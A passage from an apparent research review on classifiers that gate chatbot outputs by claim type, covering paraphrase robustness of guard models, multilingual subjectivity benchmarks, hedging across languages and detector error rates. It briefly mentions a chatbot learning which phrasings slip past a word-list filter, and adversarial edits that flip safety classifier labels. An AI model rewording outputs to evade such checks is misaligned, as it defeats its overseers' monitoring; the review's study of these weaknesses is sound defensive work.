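On average across the models, the most persuasive wordings included the tone people use with children, formal language, appeals to authority, and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". Questions, weak claims with "might", and reports such as "My brother believes..." were the least persuasive. Larger models were generally less easily persuaded than smaller ones, though all the models were open and had at most 30 billion parameters.

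EoBench measures belief, not labelling, so it is only indirect evidence about a gate. A model could accept that London is the capital of France and still correctly label the sentence as a factual claim. Some of the differences between wordings are also reasonable, since "My brother believes" doesn't commit the speaker to the claim, and a model told to "suppose" that London is the capital may just be following the instruction.

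The result matters most for a judge deciding whether a claim needs checking. If an authoritative tone leads the judge to accept a false claim, it may label a guess as established fact. The same phrasing causes a different error with the cue list, which would label "Remember that ibuprofen cures flu" as advice because it starts with a command. The false claim would then never reach the fact-checker.

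### Training on paraphrases

A classifier might learn to ignore phrasing if its training includes paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos trained a guard model this way without new human labels. They collected the model's scores for a reply and its paraphrases, chose one target score for the whole set, and trained the model to move every score towards it.

Training towards the mean score of a set of paraphrases often produced the fewest label changes between them, but it made the models label too many things safe and lowered their accuracy on a standard safety test. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95, and scores above 0.5 count as safe. Their mean is 0.55, so a model trained towards it would label all five safe, although it had labelled three of them unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos instead checked whether a few high scores were skewing the set upwards. If so, they used a lower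 target, such as the 25th percentile, which is 0.3 here.

With the cautious target, flip rates fell by an average of 58% across the six models. Accuracy rose slightly in five and was almost unchanged in the sixth. But the method only makes a model consistent, so if the model misjudges most paraphrases of a reply, training can teach it to misjudge the rest.

The improvement carried over only partly to styles that weren't in the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard model, the flip rate fell from 58% to 37% on replies confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% on those confidently rated safe. For IBM's larger model, it fell from 20% to 17% on the unsafe replies and rose from 19% to 27% on the safe ones. Training against deliberate edits helped only a little in the competition that Przybyła and colleagues ran. One of the three classifiers had been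 trained on earlier successful edits, which made its labels harder to change on propaganda and rumours, but the teams still found edits that changed them in nearly all cases.

Training on paraphrases can also make a classifier rely more on style. In *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, Heil and Bang (2025) trained models to separate subjective from objective news sentences. GPT-4o rewrote each training sentence in the opposite style, using set styles such as "emotional", "partisan" and "exaggerated" for the subjective versions. In some runs, GPT-4o then corrected rewritten sentences that didn't fit their label. The table gives the average of the two classes' F1 scores on development sentences. These averages are calculated from the class scores because the published averages don't always match them.

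| Training data | Model first trained on emotions | Model first trained on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| With two paraphrases each | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| With six paraphrases each | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With two corrected paraphrases each | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| With six corrected paraphrases each | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Heil and Bang expected the paraphrases to help but rejected that hypothesis. Correction helped in most cases, but the stronger model never matched the score it had reached without paraphrases. In an earlier competition, Schlicht, Khellaf and Altiok (2023, *DWReCO at CheckThat! 2023*) found that, in English and Turkish, extra training sentences generated in subjective styles worked better than plain paraphrases.

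Even if such training had worked well, it would have served a different purpose from a gate's, which is to give a claim the same label when it is reworded. One of Heil and Bang's objective sentences reads "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month", and its subjective paraphrase begins "A promising turnaround is on the horizon". A detector of subjective style should label these differently. But both sentences make a forecast that a reader could check next month, so a gate that sorts by claim type should label both forecasts as inferences.

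## Do the cues work in other languages?

Heil and Bang worked with English news sentences, but the competition they entered, CheckThat! 2025, also covered eight other languages. Its results are a broad test of whether software can separate opinion from fact outside English. Other researchers have compared hedges across five languages and tested a pair of Turkish verb endings that textbooks say mark the source of a speaker's information.

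### Opinions in nine languages

More than 20 teams built programs to decide whether a news sentence expresses its author's own view. Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues (2025) give two Bulgarian examples in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity*. "Trump's words are just words, while Obama's mean war" is labelled subjective. "I felt stupid when I learned the facts" is labelled objective, because the rules usually treat reports of one's own feelings as objective. The rules also treat a sentence as objective if it only reports someone else's opinion. They count speculation as subjective, so many inferences end up in the same class as opinions.

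The organisers supplied labelled training sentences in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, German and Italian. The final test left out Bulgarian and added Greek, Polish, Romanian and Ukrainian. For those four languages, teams' programs had to use what they had learned from the others. The table gives the best macro-F1 in each language. The agreement figures are kappa for German, Romanian and Arabic, and alpha for Italian, English and Greek.

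| Language | Training sentences supplied | Best macro-F1 | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | yes | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Romanian | no | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Italian | yes | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| English | yes | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Polish | no | 0.69 | one annotator |
| Arabic | yes | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Ukrainian | no | 0.64 | one annotator |
| Greek | no | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The abstract of the overview swaps the last two scores. The figures here come from its results table, where Greek has the lowest.

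### Why the scores differ

The best scores average 0.79 in the four languages with training sentences and 0.66 in the four without, so missing training data may explain the lower scores. But Romanian had no training sentences and still matched English. Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, reached 0.79 on Romanian with a multilingual model that had seen no labelled Romanian sentences. Romanian's close relation to Italian may have helped, but Polish and Ukrainian are related to Bulgarian and scored much lower.

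Fasulo, Babboni and Tedeschini (2025), in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025*, tested the effect of missing training data more directly. They trained a multilingual model on Arabic, Bulgarian and German, and it scored 0.74 on English and Italian sentences together. The same kind of model scored 0.67 on English when trained on English and 0.77 on Italian when trained on Italian. For these two languages, labelled examples from other languages were about as useful as examples from the language itself.

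The test sets were small, and most of their sentences were objective. The Romanian set had only 52 subjective sentences and the Greek set had 48, so chance can move the measured recall for subjective sentences by more than ten percentage points in either direction. The Romanian sentences also came from only four articles, so a few plainly written articles could have raised the score. Less than one point separates Romanian, Italian and English in the table, so their order is not meaningful. The gap between German and Greek, however, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

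A program that called all 284 Greek test sentences objective would have a macro-F1 of 0.45, only about five points below the winner. Seven of the 13 teams that tried Greek scored below 0.45.

Unclear labels are another possible cause, but agreement between annotators doesn't predict the scores either. Romanian had the lowest agreement and one of the highest scores. The organisers sampled 300 Romanian sentences, but the test set has 206, and Ruggeri and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the organisers dropped the sentences on which the two annotators disagreed, the rest would have been unusually easy. In English, three people labelled each sentence, and their combined labels can be steadier than any one person's. In German, the annotators discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

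Agreement also depends on the articles. The same three German speakers reached a kappa of 0.70 on the 2024 German test sentences and 0.55 on the 2025 ones.

Polish and Ukrainian had one annotator each, so nobody can calculate agreement between annotators for them. One published Ukrainian example suggests that this matters. The sentence reports a vice-chancellor's belief that European regulation is not coping with a task, and it is labelled "subjective". Under the competition's rules, an opinion that the author merely reports should be labelled objective, so a program that followed the rules would lose a mark on this sentence.

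### The Arabic labels

Arabic had the most training sentences of any language, yet its best score was only 0.69. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team's early attempts on Arabic never scored above about 0.55, whichever model or prompt they used. When the team looked into why, they found labels that seemed to break the competition's own rules. A sentence praising "the heroes of Jenin camp" and calling for a united front against "the enemy" was labelled objective, while an announcement of a live broadcast from the World Cup was labelled subjective.

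They then tried to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the labels:

- They translated the Arabic sentences into English with DeepL, a translation program. The score stayed below 0.6.
- One of the team, a native speaker of Arabic, relabelled a small number of sentences. The score rose to 0.65.
- They ran a similar test on the Arabic sentences from the 2023 competition. The score was 0.84.

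The 2023 result is the most convincing because it shows that software can do this task well in Arabic. The relabelling is weaker evidence, since it was small and a member of the team whose system was being scored did it. Elbouanani and colleagues also could not reproduce the 0.80 that the creators of the newer Arabic set had reported with a similar method, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

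The Arabic annotators agreed with each other more than the English annotators did, but their labels could still be wrong because they may have misread the rules in the same way.

When a single model is trained on several languages, poor labels in one can worsen its results in the others. When Fasulo and colleagues removed Arabic from a multilingual model's training and test data, its macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.78, though some of that rise came from dropping the hardest test sentences. Sahitaj and colleagues translated the other languages' training sentences into German and added them in stages to the German ones. Adding English, Italian and Bulgarian raised the score on German development sentences from 0.73 to 0.77, and then adding Arabic brought it back to 0.73. However, the team also used a learning rate four times as high in that last run, which may have caused some of the drop.

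Some cues may also work differently in Arabic. Fasulo and colleagues gave their model a score for how positive or negative each sentence sounded. In English news, a strongly negative tone often went with a subjective label, and adding the score raised the F1 for subjective sentences from 0.48 to 0.53. In Italian, that F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68. In Arabic, the link between negative tone and subjectivity was unclear or even reversed, and macro-F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.57. Given the doubts about the labels, the difference could come from Arabic news itself or from the people who labelled it.

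The ranking of languages also changes from one test to another. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) uses a classifier that Schlicht and colleagues trained for the 2023 competition. The classifier's F1 was 0.87 for Turkish, 0.78 for English and 0.74 for German. German ranked last there but first in 2025.

No newer round of this competition can settle the matter, because the 2026 round has no task on identifying subjective sentences. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks, which are finding the sources of scientific claims, checking numerical claims and writing fact-checking articles.

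Bad labels probably explain much of the Arabic result, and the shortage of subjective sentences makes the Greek result hard to interpret. The competition can't show how much of the remaining variation in results comes from the languages themselves, because each language had different articles and annotators. A fair comparison would use the same content in every language.

### Hedging in five languages

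Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied epistemic markers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language. The prompt included ten sample answers, five that sounded certain and five that sounded uncertain. Three speakers of each language then rated the strength of the expressions GPT-4o had produced, and the researchers sorted these expressions into weak, moderate and strong.

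The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The second column shows how often the model included a marker, and the third covers only the answers that had one.

| Language | Answers with a marker | Strength of the markers | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 42% strong, 4% weak | 81% |
| French | 89% | 9% weak | 76% |
| German | 55% | 53% strong | 78% |
| Japanese | 77% | 59% weak | 77% |
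| Mandarin | 23% | 80% strong | 76% |

GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese and Mandarin, but it mostly sounded doubtful in Japanese and certain in Mandarin. The differences broadly match what linguists have reported about people. Japanese speakers routinely use many weak markers, while German and Mandarin speakers use more strong ones. Hedging in academic writing also varies by language, so English is not a neutral standard. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites studies in which educational research texts contained more hedges in English than in Malay, and native English speakers hedged more than native Vietnamese speakers in foreign studies journals.

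Suppose a company decides, after testing in English, to hold back every answer with a weak marker. This rule would block about 4% of GPT-4o's marked answers in English and 59% in Japanese, although the model's accuracy differs by only four points between the two languages.

The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4o left out the marker in most English and Mandarin answers, and the answers that included one may not be typical. The sample expressions came from speakers of each language, so a model that copied them would reproduce some of the national differences without learning them in training. The raters agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.26 for Mandarin to 0.45 for English. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may hedge differently.

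### Why a translated word list fails

Phrases that look like translations of each other can differ in strength. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, "I think" was rated weak in English, while the German "Ich denke" and the French "Je pense que" were rated moderate. "It is likely" was moderate in English, as was "C'est probablement" in French, but the German "Es ist wahrscheinlich" was weak. Agreement was low, so other raters might have placed some of these phrases differently. Still, the ratings don't support translating an English list of hedges and keeping the English strengths.

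Cues for advice can fail in the same way. A translated list might pair "should" with the German verb "sollen" and so label "Ibuprofen soll Fieber senken" as advice, when the sentence normally makes a second-hand factual claim, that ibuprofen is said to lower fever. French instructions often use the infinitive, as in "Prendre au cours d'un repas" (literally "to take during a meal"), so a program that looked only for command forms would miss them.

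Readers also react differently to hedges in different languages. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions. The participants saw only the start of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. Each person did half the questions in English and half in the other language, which rules out the explanation that, say, Japanese speakers are more trusting than French speakers.

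The Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. They may have treated the hedges as ordinary politeness, since hedges are so common in Japanese. Participants also relied on answers with strong markers more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%), German (62%) or French (55%).

Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o in Japanese, that gives 0.79 × 0.149, or a 12% chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader accepts it. In English, it gives 0.66 × 0.113, or 7%. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't protect readers from its confident mistakes. If a company added hedges to its Japanese replies as a warning, they might have little effect.

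The researchers left Mandarin out of this experiment because the models produced too few weak markers in it to test.

### A verb ending that marks the source

Turkish seems to offer a better cue than the optional English "reportedly", because speakers who describe a past event usually have to choose an ending for the verb. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) explain the textbook rule with two sentences:

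- "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali, and it suggests that the speaker witnessed this.
- "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali. The speaker inferred it or heard it from someone.

Linguists write the endings as *-DI* and *-mIş*. The capitals stand for sounds that change to fit the verb, which is why the examples have "-dü" and "-müş". Even under the textbook rule, *-mIş* doesn't separate inference from report, so the ending still wouldn't determine whether a gate should check the speaker's reasoning or find the person who made the claim.

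Linguists also disagree about *-DI*. Some think it marks direct evidence, while others think it marks only past tense and that listeners infer from context that the speaker was there. Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether the choice of ending also depends on how much the speaker trusts the source.

They asked 75 native speakers living in Turkey to complete the last word of a sentence. All the sentences gave second-hand information, but some named a trustworthy source, as in "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water...", and others named a less reliable one, as in "According to the lady next door, the water...".

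| Source | *-DI* | *-mIş* | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 48.5% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| Low trust | 36.5% | 33.9% | 29.5% |

People used *-mIş* more often for the neighbour than for the city, although the information was second-hand in both cases. This suggests that the ending, which speakers can't easily leave out, reflects how firmly the speaker stands behind the claim as well as where the information came from.

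Relying on *-mIş* as a cue would have missed most of the second-hand claims. All 3,000 answers completed a second-hand claim, but only 856 (29%) had the ending, or 40% of the answers with one of the two endings. The sentences began with "according to", which already named the source, so speakers may have felt less need to mark it on the verb. *-mIş* might be more common in sentences without that opening. The experiment had no first-hand claims, so it can't show how often *-mIş* would wrongly mark a claim as second-hand.

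### What models do with the endings

Karakaş and Şimşek gave 200 such sentences to ten language models in three ways. They let the models fill the gap freely, told them to use the past tense, or offered a choice between the two endings. Most of the models were small and open, and several had extra training on Turkish.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, came closest to the human pattern. When told to use the past tense, it used *-mIş* in 2% of usable high-trust answers and 15% of low-trust ones. People, measured the same way, used it in 32% and 48%. Like people, the model used *-mIş* more often when trust was low, but it used *-DI* far more often than *-mIş* in both conditions.

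Other models were less consistent. Orbita, a Turkish model, used *-mIş* more for trustworthy sources in the free test, the reverse of what people did, but it shifted in the expected direction when the prompt changed. One model gave no usable answers in the first two tests. When the models had to choose between two endings, eight of the ten shifted at least slightly in the same direction as people, but none of these shifts was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested. Some models picked the same option almost every time. The *-DI* form was always option A, so a habit of answering "A" would look like a preference for *-DI*.

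The results may not hold for the strongest current models, which the study didn't include. But they show why a gate shouldn't treat *-DI* in a chatbot's reply as a sign of direct evidence. A chatbot hasn't witnessed the burst pipe or the meeting it describes, so under the textbook rule it would need *-mIş* for nearly every past event. Yet in the free test, every model with usable answers used *-DI* more often for both kinds of source.

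### Translating before classifying

A company may prefer to translate every reply into English and run one English gate, which works only if the translation keeps the cues. Several teams in the 2025 competition used some form of translation.

The cues in Turkish verb endings can be lost or changed in translation. The ending of "görmüş" shows that the speaker wasn't there, but not whether they were told about the event or inferred it. Translating it as "saw" loses the cue, and adding "reportedly" or "apparently" forces a choice between report and inference. In the other direction, "Ahmet saw Ali" doesn't show whether the speaker was there, so the translator has to guess which Turkish ending to use.

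Modals in other languages have English equivalents, but mistranslating one can change a claim's label. *ACES* (2022), a collection of deliberately flawed translations, includes a German sentence that says a freedom "könnte" (might) end. The flawed translation says it "will end". Under the short cue list used earlier to test rewording, this error changes the label from inference to fact. *ACES* tests whether automatic measures of translation quality detect such errors. Because the wrong modals were inserted by hand, it doesn't show how often real translation programs make this mistake. These programs usually translate hedges correctly, but they sometimes omit or mistranslate one.

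Translation by a language model may add further distortion. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it, even if the length stays about the same. In medical texts, repeated paraphrasing could gradually weaken signs of uncertainty. The study covered rewriting, not translation, but a model that translates also has to choose new words for each hedge.

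Translation may also add hedges. *Hedges in Bidirectional Translations of Publicity-Oriented Documents* (2023) examined official political texts from China and the United Nations and their translations, and found that hedges tended to be more frequent in English. If translators add some of these hedges to suit English readers, an English gate will detect caution that the Chinese author didn't express.

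Tests of whole classifiers give little support for translating first. Fasulo and colleagues translated the competition's Arabic sentences into English before training, and their results became slightly worse. They suggest that the translation program made errors, lost culturally specific shades of meaning, and didn't match the tone of the Arabic. Elbouanani and colleagues saw no improvement from translating with DeepL either. But both teams used the Arabic sentences with the doubtful labels, which translation can't correct, so neither result shows how translation would affect a well-labelled set.

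The German experiment by Sahitaj and colleagues suggests that translating training data is less risky than translating a chatbot's replies before they reach the gate. If one training sentence in twenty loses its hedge, a classifier can still learn from the other nineteen, but the gate has only the translated reply and can't correct the mistake.

A check that translates the English version back and compares it with the original can miss the losses that matter to a gate. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports that some grammatical features disappear in the first translation and reappear in the next. For example, Spanish and Russian can place the subject after the verb where English normally doesn't, and this order sometimes came back in a later translation although the English in between lacked it. A Turkish *-mIş* could return in the same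 way if the program happened to produce that ending again. The Turkish texts would then match, even though the English sentence that the gate had classified contained no sign of hearsay.

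## Is wording good enough to decide which outputs are released?

Rewording, a new genre or another language can raise a gate's error rate. The harm from these errors depends on how rare the target claims are and what the gate does after detecting one.

### When advice is rare

Cheng and colleagues tested IBM's detector of health advice on a set of samples, 60% of which contained advice. The detector reached 90% precision and 85% recall. It wrongly flagged 23 of the 161 harmless samples, a false positive rate of 14.3%.

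Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 outputs in a service give health advice, and the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

1. It catches 85% of the 50 advisory outputs, or about 43, and misses about 7.
2. It wrongly flags 14.3% of the other 950, or about 136.
3. It therefore raises about 179 flags, of which 43 are right, so its precision is 24%.

The detector is the same, but harmless outputs now outnumber the advice by 19 to 1, so a modest false positive rate produces three times as many false flags as correct ones. The 24% precision is also imprecise because the false positive rate was estimated from only 161 samples. The true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 20%, which would put precision between 33% and 18%.

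The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that error rates carry over. Cheng and colleagues tested that assumption by running the detector on 5,000 samples from a real service. Its false positive rate there was only 2.86%, probably because 4,642 of the samples had nothing to do with health and were easy to reject. But only 8 samples contained advice. The published rates imply that the detector found all 8 and raised 143 false flags, so its precision was about 5%, far worse than in the calculation above despite the lower false positive rate.

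A version with less training had a false positive rate of 0.70%, or 35 false flags. Its accuracy figure implies that it missed 3 of the 8 pieces of advice. Eight cases are too few to estimate recall, but a company that picked this version for its low false positive rate might miss much of the advice the gate was meant to catch.

The 2.86% false positive rate also may not hold for a chatbot that answers only health questions. Of the 5,000 samples, 350 discussed health without giving advice. If all 143 false flags were among those 350, their false positive rate would be 41%.

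### Ten sentences in one answer

A gate that judges each sentence separately has several chances to go wrong in one answer. If none of ten sentences gives advice, and the detector has an independent 14.3% chance of flagging each, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − 0.143)¹⁰ = 0.79

The table repeats the calculation for the two rates from the real service.

| False positive rate per sentence | Harmless ten-sentence answers with at least one false flag |
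|---|---|
| 14.3% | 79% |
| 2.86% | 25% |
| 0.70% | 7% |

The detector would need a rate of about 0.5% per sentence to keep the last figure at 5%. Using the published rates here also assumes that they hold for single sentences. Cheng and colleagues measured them on whole samples, which could be longer or shorter.

It is also doubtful that the detector's errors are independent. Sentences in one answer share a subject and a style, so if medical vocabulary misleads the detector in the first sentence, it will probably do so again in the fourth. If the detector always flagged either all ten sentences or none, only 14.3% of harmless answers would have a false flag. The true share is probably somewhere between that and the 79% expected if errors were independent. The average number of false flags per answer is 1.4 in both cases, but a company that blocks whole answers would block fewer harmless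 ones if the flags cluster.

A detector is less likely to miss all the advice in an answer that contains several pieces of it. If an answer contains three pieces and the detector has an independent 15% chance of missing each, it misses all three only 0.3% of the time. Shared phrasing also reduces this benefit, since a chatbot that writes "many people find" once is likely to write it again, and the detector may miss the advice each time.

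### Matching the error to the action

Whether 136 false flags in 1,000 outputs are tolerable depends on what happens to those outputs.

- **Adding a notice**, such as a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, costs the reader a few seconds. But people who see the notice under answers about the history of aspirin may stop reading it.
- **Sending the output to a stronger checker** costs some money and delay. A precision of 24% is no obstacle here, because 179 careful checks are cheaper than 1,000. Missed advice matters more, since the stronger checker never sees it.
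- **Rewriting** can damage a good answer. A program told to remove advice might turn "Do not take more than six tablets a day" into a remark about typical doses, and the patient would lose a warning.
- **Blocking** leaves the user without an answer they were entitled to.

In the example, the detector wrongly blocks about 3.2 outputs for every one it rightly blocks. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if releasing one piece of advice does more than roughly 3.2 times as much harm as withholding one harmless answer. That may be true of dosing instructions for a child, but probably not of a tip to drink more water.

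Designers can make this choice when they set the detector's threshold. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025), a paper on using cheap and expensive models together, describes how a user can set a target for recall and get the best precision available, or set a target for precision and get the best recall. A recall target suits a filter that passes outputs to a second check, and a precision target suits a filter that blocks them.

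The same error can also call for different actions in different services. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) describes a business system that compares ordinary claims with source documents and applies stricter validation to numerical or financially critical ones. Company policy then determines whether the system releases a claim, sends it for review or withholds it.

### A cheap first filter

A word list takes almost no compute and gives an answer in milliseconds. Large services can't run their best model on everything. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes video platforms that receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day, where a small model screens out low-risk videos so that a larger one examines only the rest.

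The two stages can do better together than either alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their first stage, called a probe, is a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity while it processes a request. The system passes requests with very low probe scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends only the rest to a language model. The combination called the language model for less than 10% of requests and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. One version cost about a fiftieth as much to run, though the error bars were wide.

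This is good evidence for having two stages, but weaker evidence for using a word list as the first stage. Probes have access to much more than the wording, yet those trained on short requests did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design.

How much a company saves also depends on how often the first stage is unsure. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a small safety classifier with a model more than 50 times its size. When the small classifier sent 35% of replies to the larger model, the pair had an F1 of 65.0 for unsafe replies. The F1 rose to 70.2 when it sent 58%.

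A second check can raise precision, but it can't recover advice that the first one missed. If a stronger checker read the 179 outputs that the IBM detector flagged and judged 95% of each kind correctly, it would confirm 41 of the 43 pieces of advice and clear all but 7 of the 136 false flags. Precision would rise from 24% to 85%. Overall recall would fall from 85% to 82%, because the detector had already let 7 pieces of advice through and the checker would miss 2 more.

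Even the gain in precision depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the checker repeated half of the detector's false flags, 68 false flags would remain and precision would be only 38%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that models often repeat each other's mistakes. They compared two cheap classifiers, which return probabilities without any explanation, with three of the faster, cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged whether texts met written criteria, on 5,003 items that people had also judged.

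The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers, often for little benefit. On replies to health questions, the classifiers agreed with the human verdict 77% and 75% of the time, and the language models between 70% and 80%. On the errors that one classifier was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Because of this overlap, combining a classifier with a language model gained at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds, though it did save money. The tests didn't include sorting claims by type, but a company relying on a second checker should measure how many of the first one's mistakes it repeats.

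Using a word list alone to release outputs is risky because advice often contains none of the listed words. The risk grows over time if the chatbot learns which phrasings pass. But a filter saves money only if some outputs skip the expensive check, so it needs some basis for releasing them. The subject of the conversation is a safer basis than the absence of "you should". In IBM's sample from a real service, a perfect topic filter would have released the 93% of texts unrelated to health and left 358 for a careful check. A topic filter also relies on words, but discussing a fever for several turns without any medical vocabulary is harder than giving advice without an advisory verb.

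The company would still need to check some of the released outputs by hand. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the detector leaves about 821 unflagged, and 7 of them give advice. A reviewer who read 100 of the unflagged outputs at random would find about one that gives advice on average, so a small sample can easily contain none.

### A guardrail in medical consultations

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to control which outputs are released in a task where wording is a poor guide. AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot from Google, interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. The researchers defined such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests or lifestyle, tailored to the patient. After the interview, AMIE wrote a case summary and a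 draft message with its diagnosis and plan, and a doctor decided whether to send the message.

Each reply during the interview went through these steps:

1. One language model, which had instructions not to give advice, drafted the reply.
2. Another, the guardrail agent, checked the draft for individual advice. Its prompt contained the definition and many examples.
3. If it found advice, it revised the reply, with at most three attempts per turn to keep the conversation moving.

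To test the check in step 2, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier dialogues on a five-point scale, from "definitely not" to "definitely" advice. They agreed 80% of the time. The researchers averaged the labels of the two students who agreed most (over 90% of the time), and the model matched these averages 96% of the time. Excluding the harder disagreements with the third student and tuning the prompt on the same dialogues probably both raised this figure. Even at 96% accuracy, the model makes about one error every two conversations, because the dialogues averaged 13 turns. The figure also doesn't separate missed advice from false alarms.

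In the main study, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to AMIE, to a primary care doctor with little experience, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and all of them followed the same rule. An independent doctor then rated each conversation.

| | AMIE with guardrail | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the rule | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
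| "Definitely" gave advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |

AMIE also asked about more of the warning symptoms in each case than either group did, so the rule didn't stop it from taking a thorough history. The 90% is the result of the instructions and the guardrail together, and only one doctor rated each conversation for advice. The comparison with people is a little unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because doctors are used to telling patients what they think and had no training for this unusual task.

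The borderline cases resemble the indirect advice on Reddit. One AMIE message to a patient included the words "it would be helpful to get a more detailed log", referring to blood pressure readings. The sentence has no command or "should", and it could be a request for information or a recommendation to measure blood pressure more often. In another case, a nurse practitioner explained what a "complete mole" is to a patient whose pathology report mentioned one. The explanation would be general information in a textbook, but this patient had just had a miscarriage and wanted to know what the report meant for her.

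False alarms mattered little in this design, because if the guardrail agent removed a harmless remark, the patient could still get the information later in the doctor's message. An ordinary chatbot has no doctor to follow up, so its users would lose more information under the same guardrail.

### Reading the whole conversation

A judge that reads the user's messages can tell whether a sentence about blood pressure is general or personal, which no word list can. Access to the conversation isn't enough, however. The BlackRock judge had it and still missed about half of the contextual investment advice, though that model is old. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, to look for problems in chatbot replies, such as guidance without a suitable disclaimer or referral. The model saw each question with its reply and reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall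 of 0.75 on 222 hand-labelled pairs. It may do slightly worse on new pairs, because the researchers refined its instructions to improve its performance and chose it as the best of several judges on those pairs. Agreement between two people who labelled the pairs started at a kappa of only 0.58 and rose to 0.79 after discussion.

How much of the conversation the judge sees matters too. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real users in four countries, gave its judge the five turns before each reply, so the judge would not have seen anything the user mentioned earlier.

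Sometimes the conversation doesn't include the fact that determines whether an output is safe. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests whether guardrails can use a patient's profile, since an action that is safe for one person may harm another. A guardrail that sees only the text will either miss real dangers or block safe suggestions. Giving a model the profile doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well, but having it write out a check of each field before deciding reduced false flags in most models tested.

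A company could also classify the question before the chatbot answers. Ceron and colleagues trained small models to recognise requests for information and classify them by subject and by whether they need facts or analysis, with a macro-F1 between 0.81 and 0.83. The last distinction is useful for setting priorities, because chatbots gave guidance without the right caution in 21% of replies to analytical questions and 7% of replies to factual ones. But one of the questions labelled factual is "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?" A single source might answer it, but the user will probably act on the answer, so a gate for medical advice can't release the answer just because the question is labelled factual.

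### Checking sources and records

A source check compares a claim with documents, so it doesn't matter how confident the claim sounds. The gate still needs a rule for which claims to check. *DEER* (2025), a test of long reports written by AI, sorts claims into six types but treats whether a claim needs outside evidence as the critical distinction for this step. A gate for factual claims could likewise use only that distinction.

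"Supported" verdicts are more reliable than "unsupported" ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people reviewed automatic verdicts based on web evidence. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. A gate that blocked every claim marked "unsupported" would be wrong about a third of the time. It would do better to release the claims marked "supported" and look harder for evidence on the others.

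Hedges can still cause errors when a program checks claims against evidence. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) classifies the errors of programs that check medical answers. One type of error is declaring a claim correct while ignoring qualifiers in the evidence. If a leaflet says that ibuprofen "may" irritate the stomach and the chatbot says that it does, a program making this error would judge the chatbot's claim fully supported. A leaflet also cannot show that advice suits a particular patient.

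Another option is to have the model declare what kind of claim it is making and then check the declaration. Basu (*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, 2026) built such a system for AI agents that use tools such as email search. The software that runs the tools keeps a signed receipt of every call, which the model can't forge. The model labels each claim with a type, such as direct tool output, an inference, a cited source or an absence of results, and a checker handles each type differently. For "You have three emails from Alice", it looks for the number three in the receipt. For "Alice seems worried", it checks only that emails from Alice exist, because the worry is an inference.

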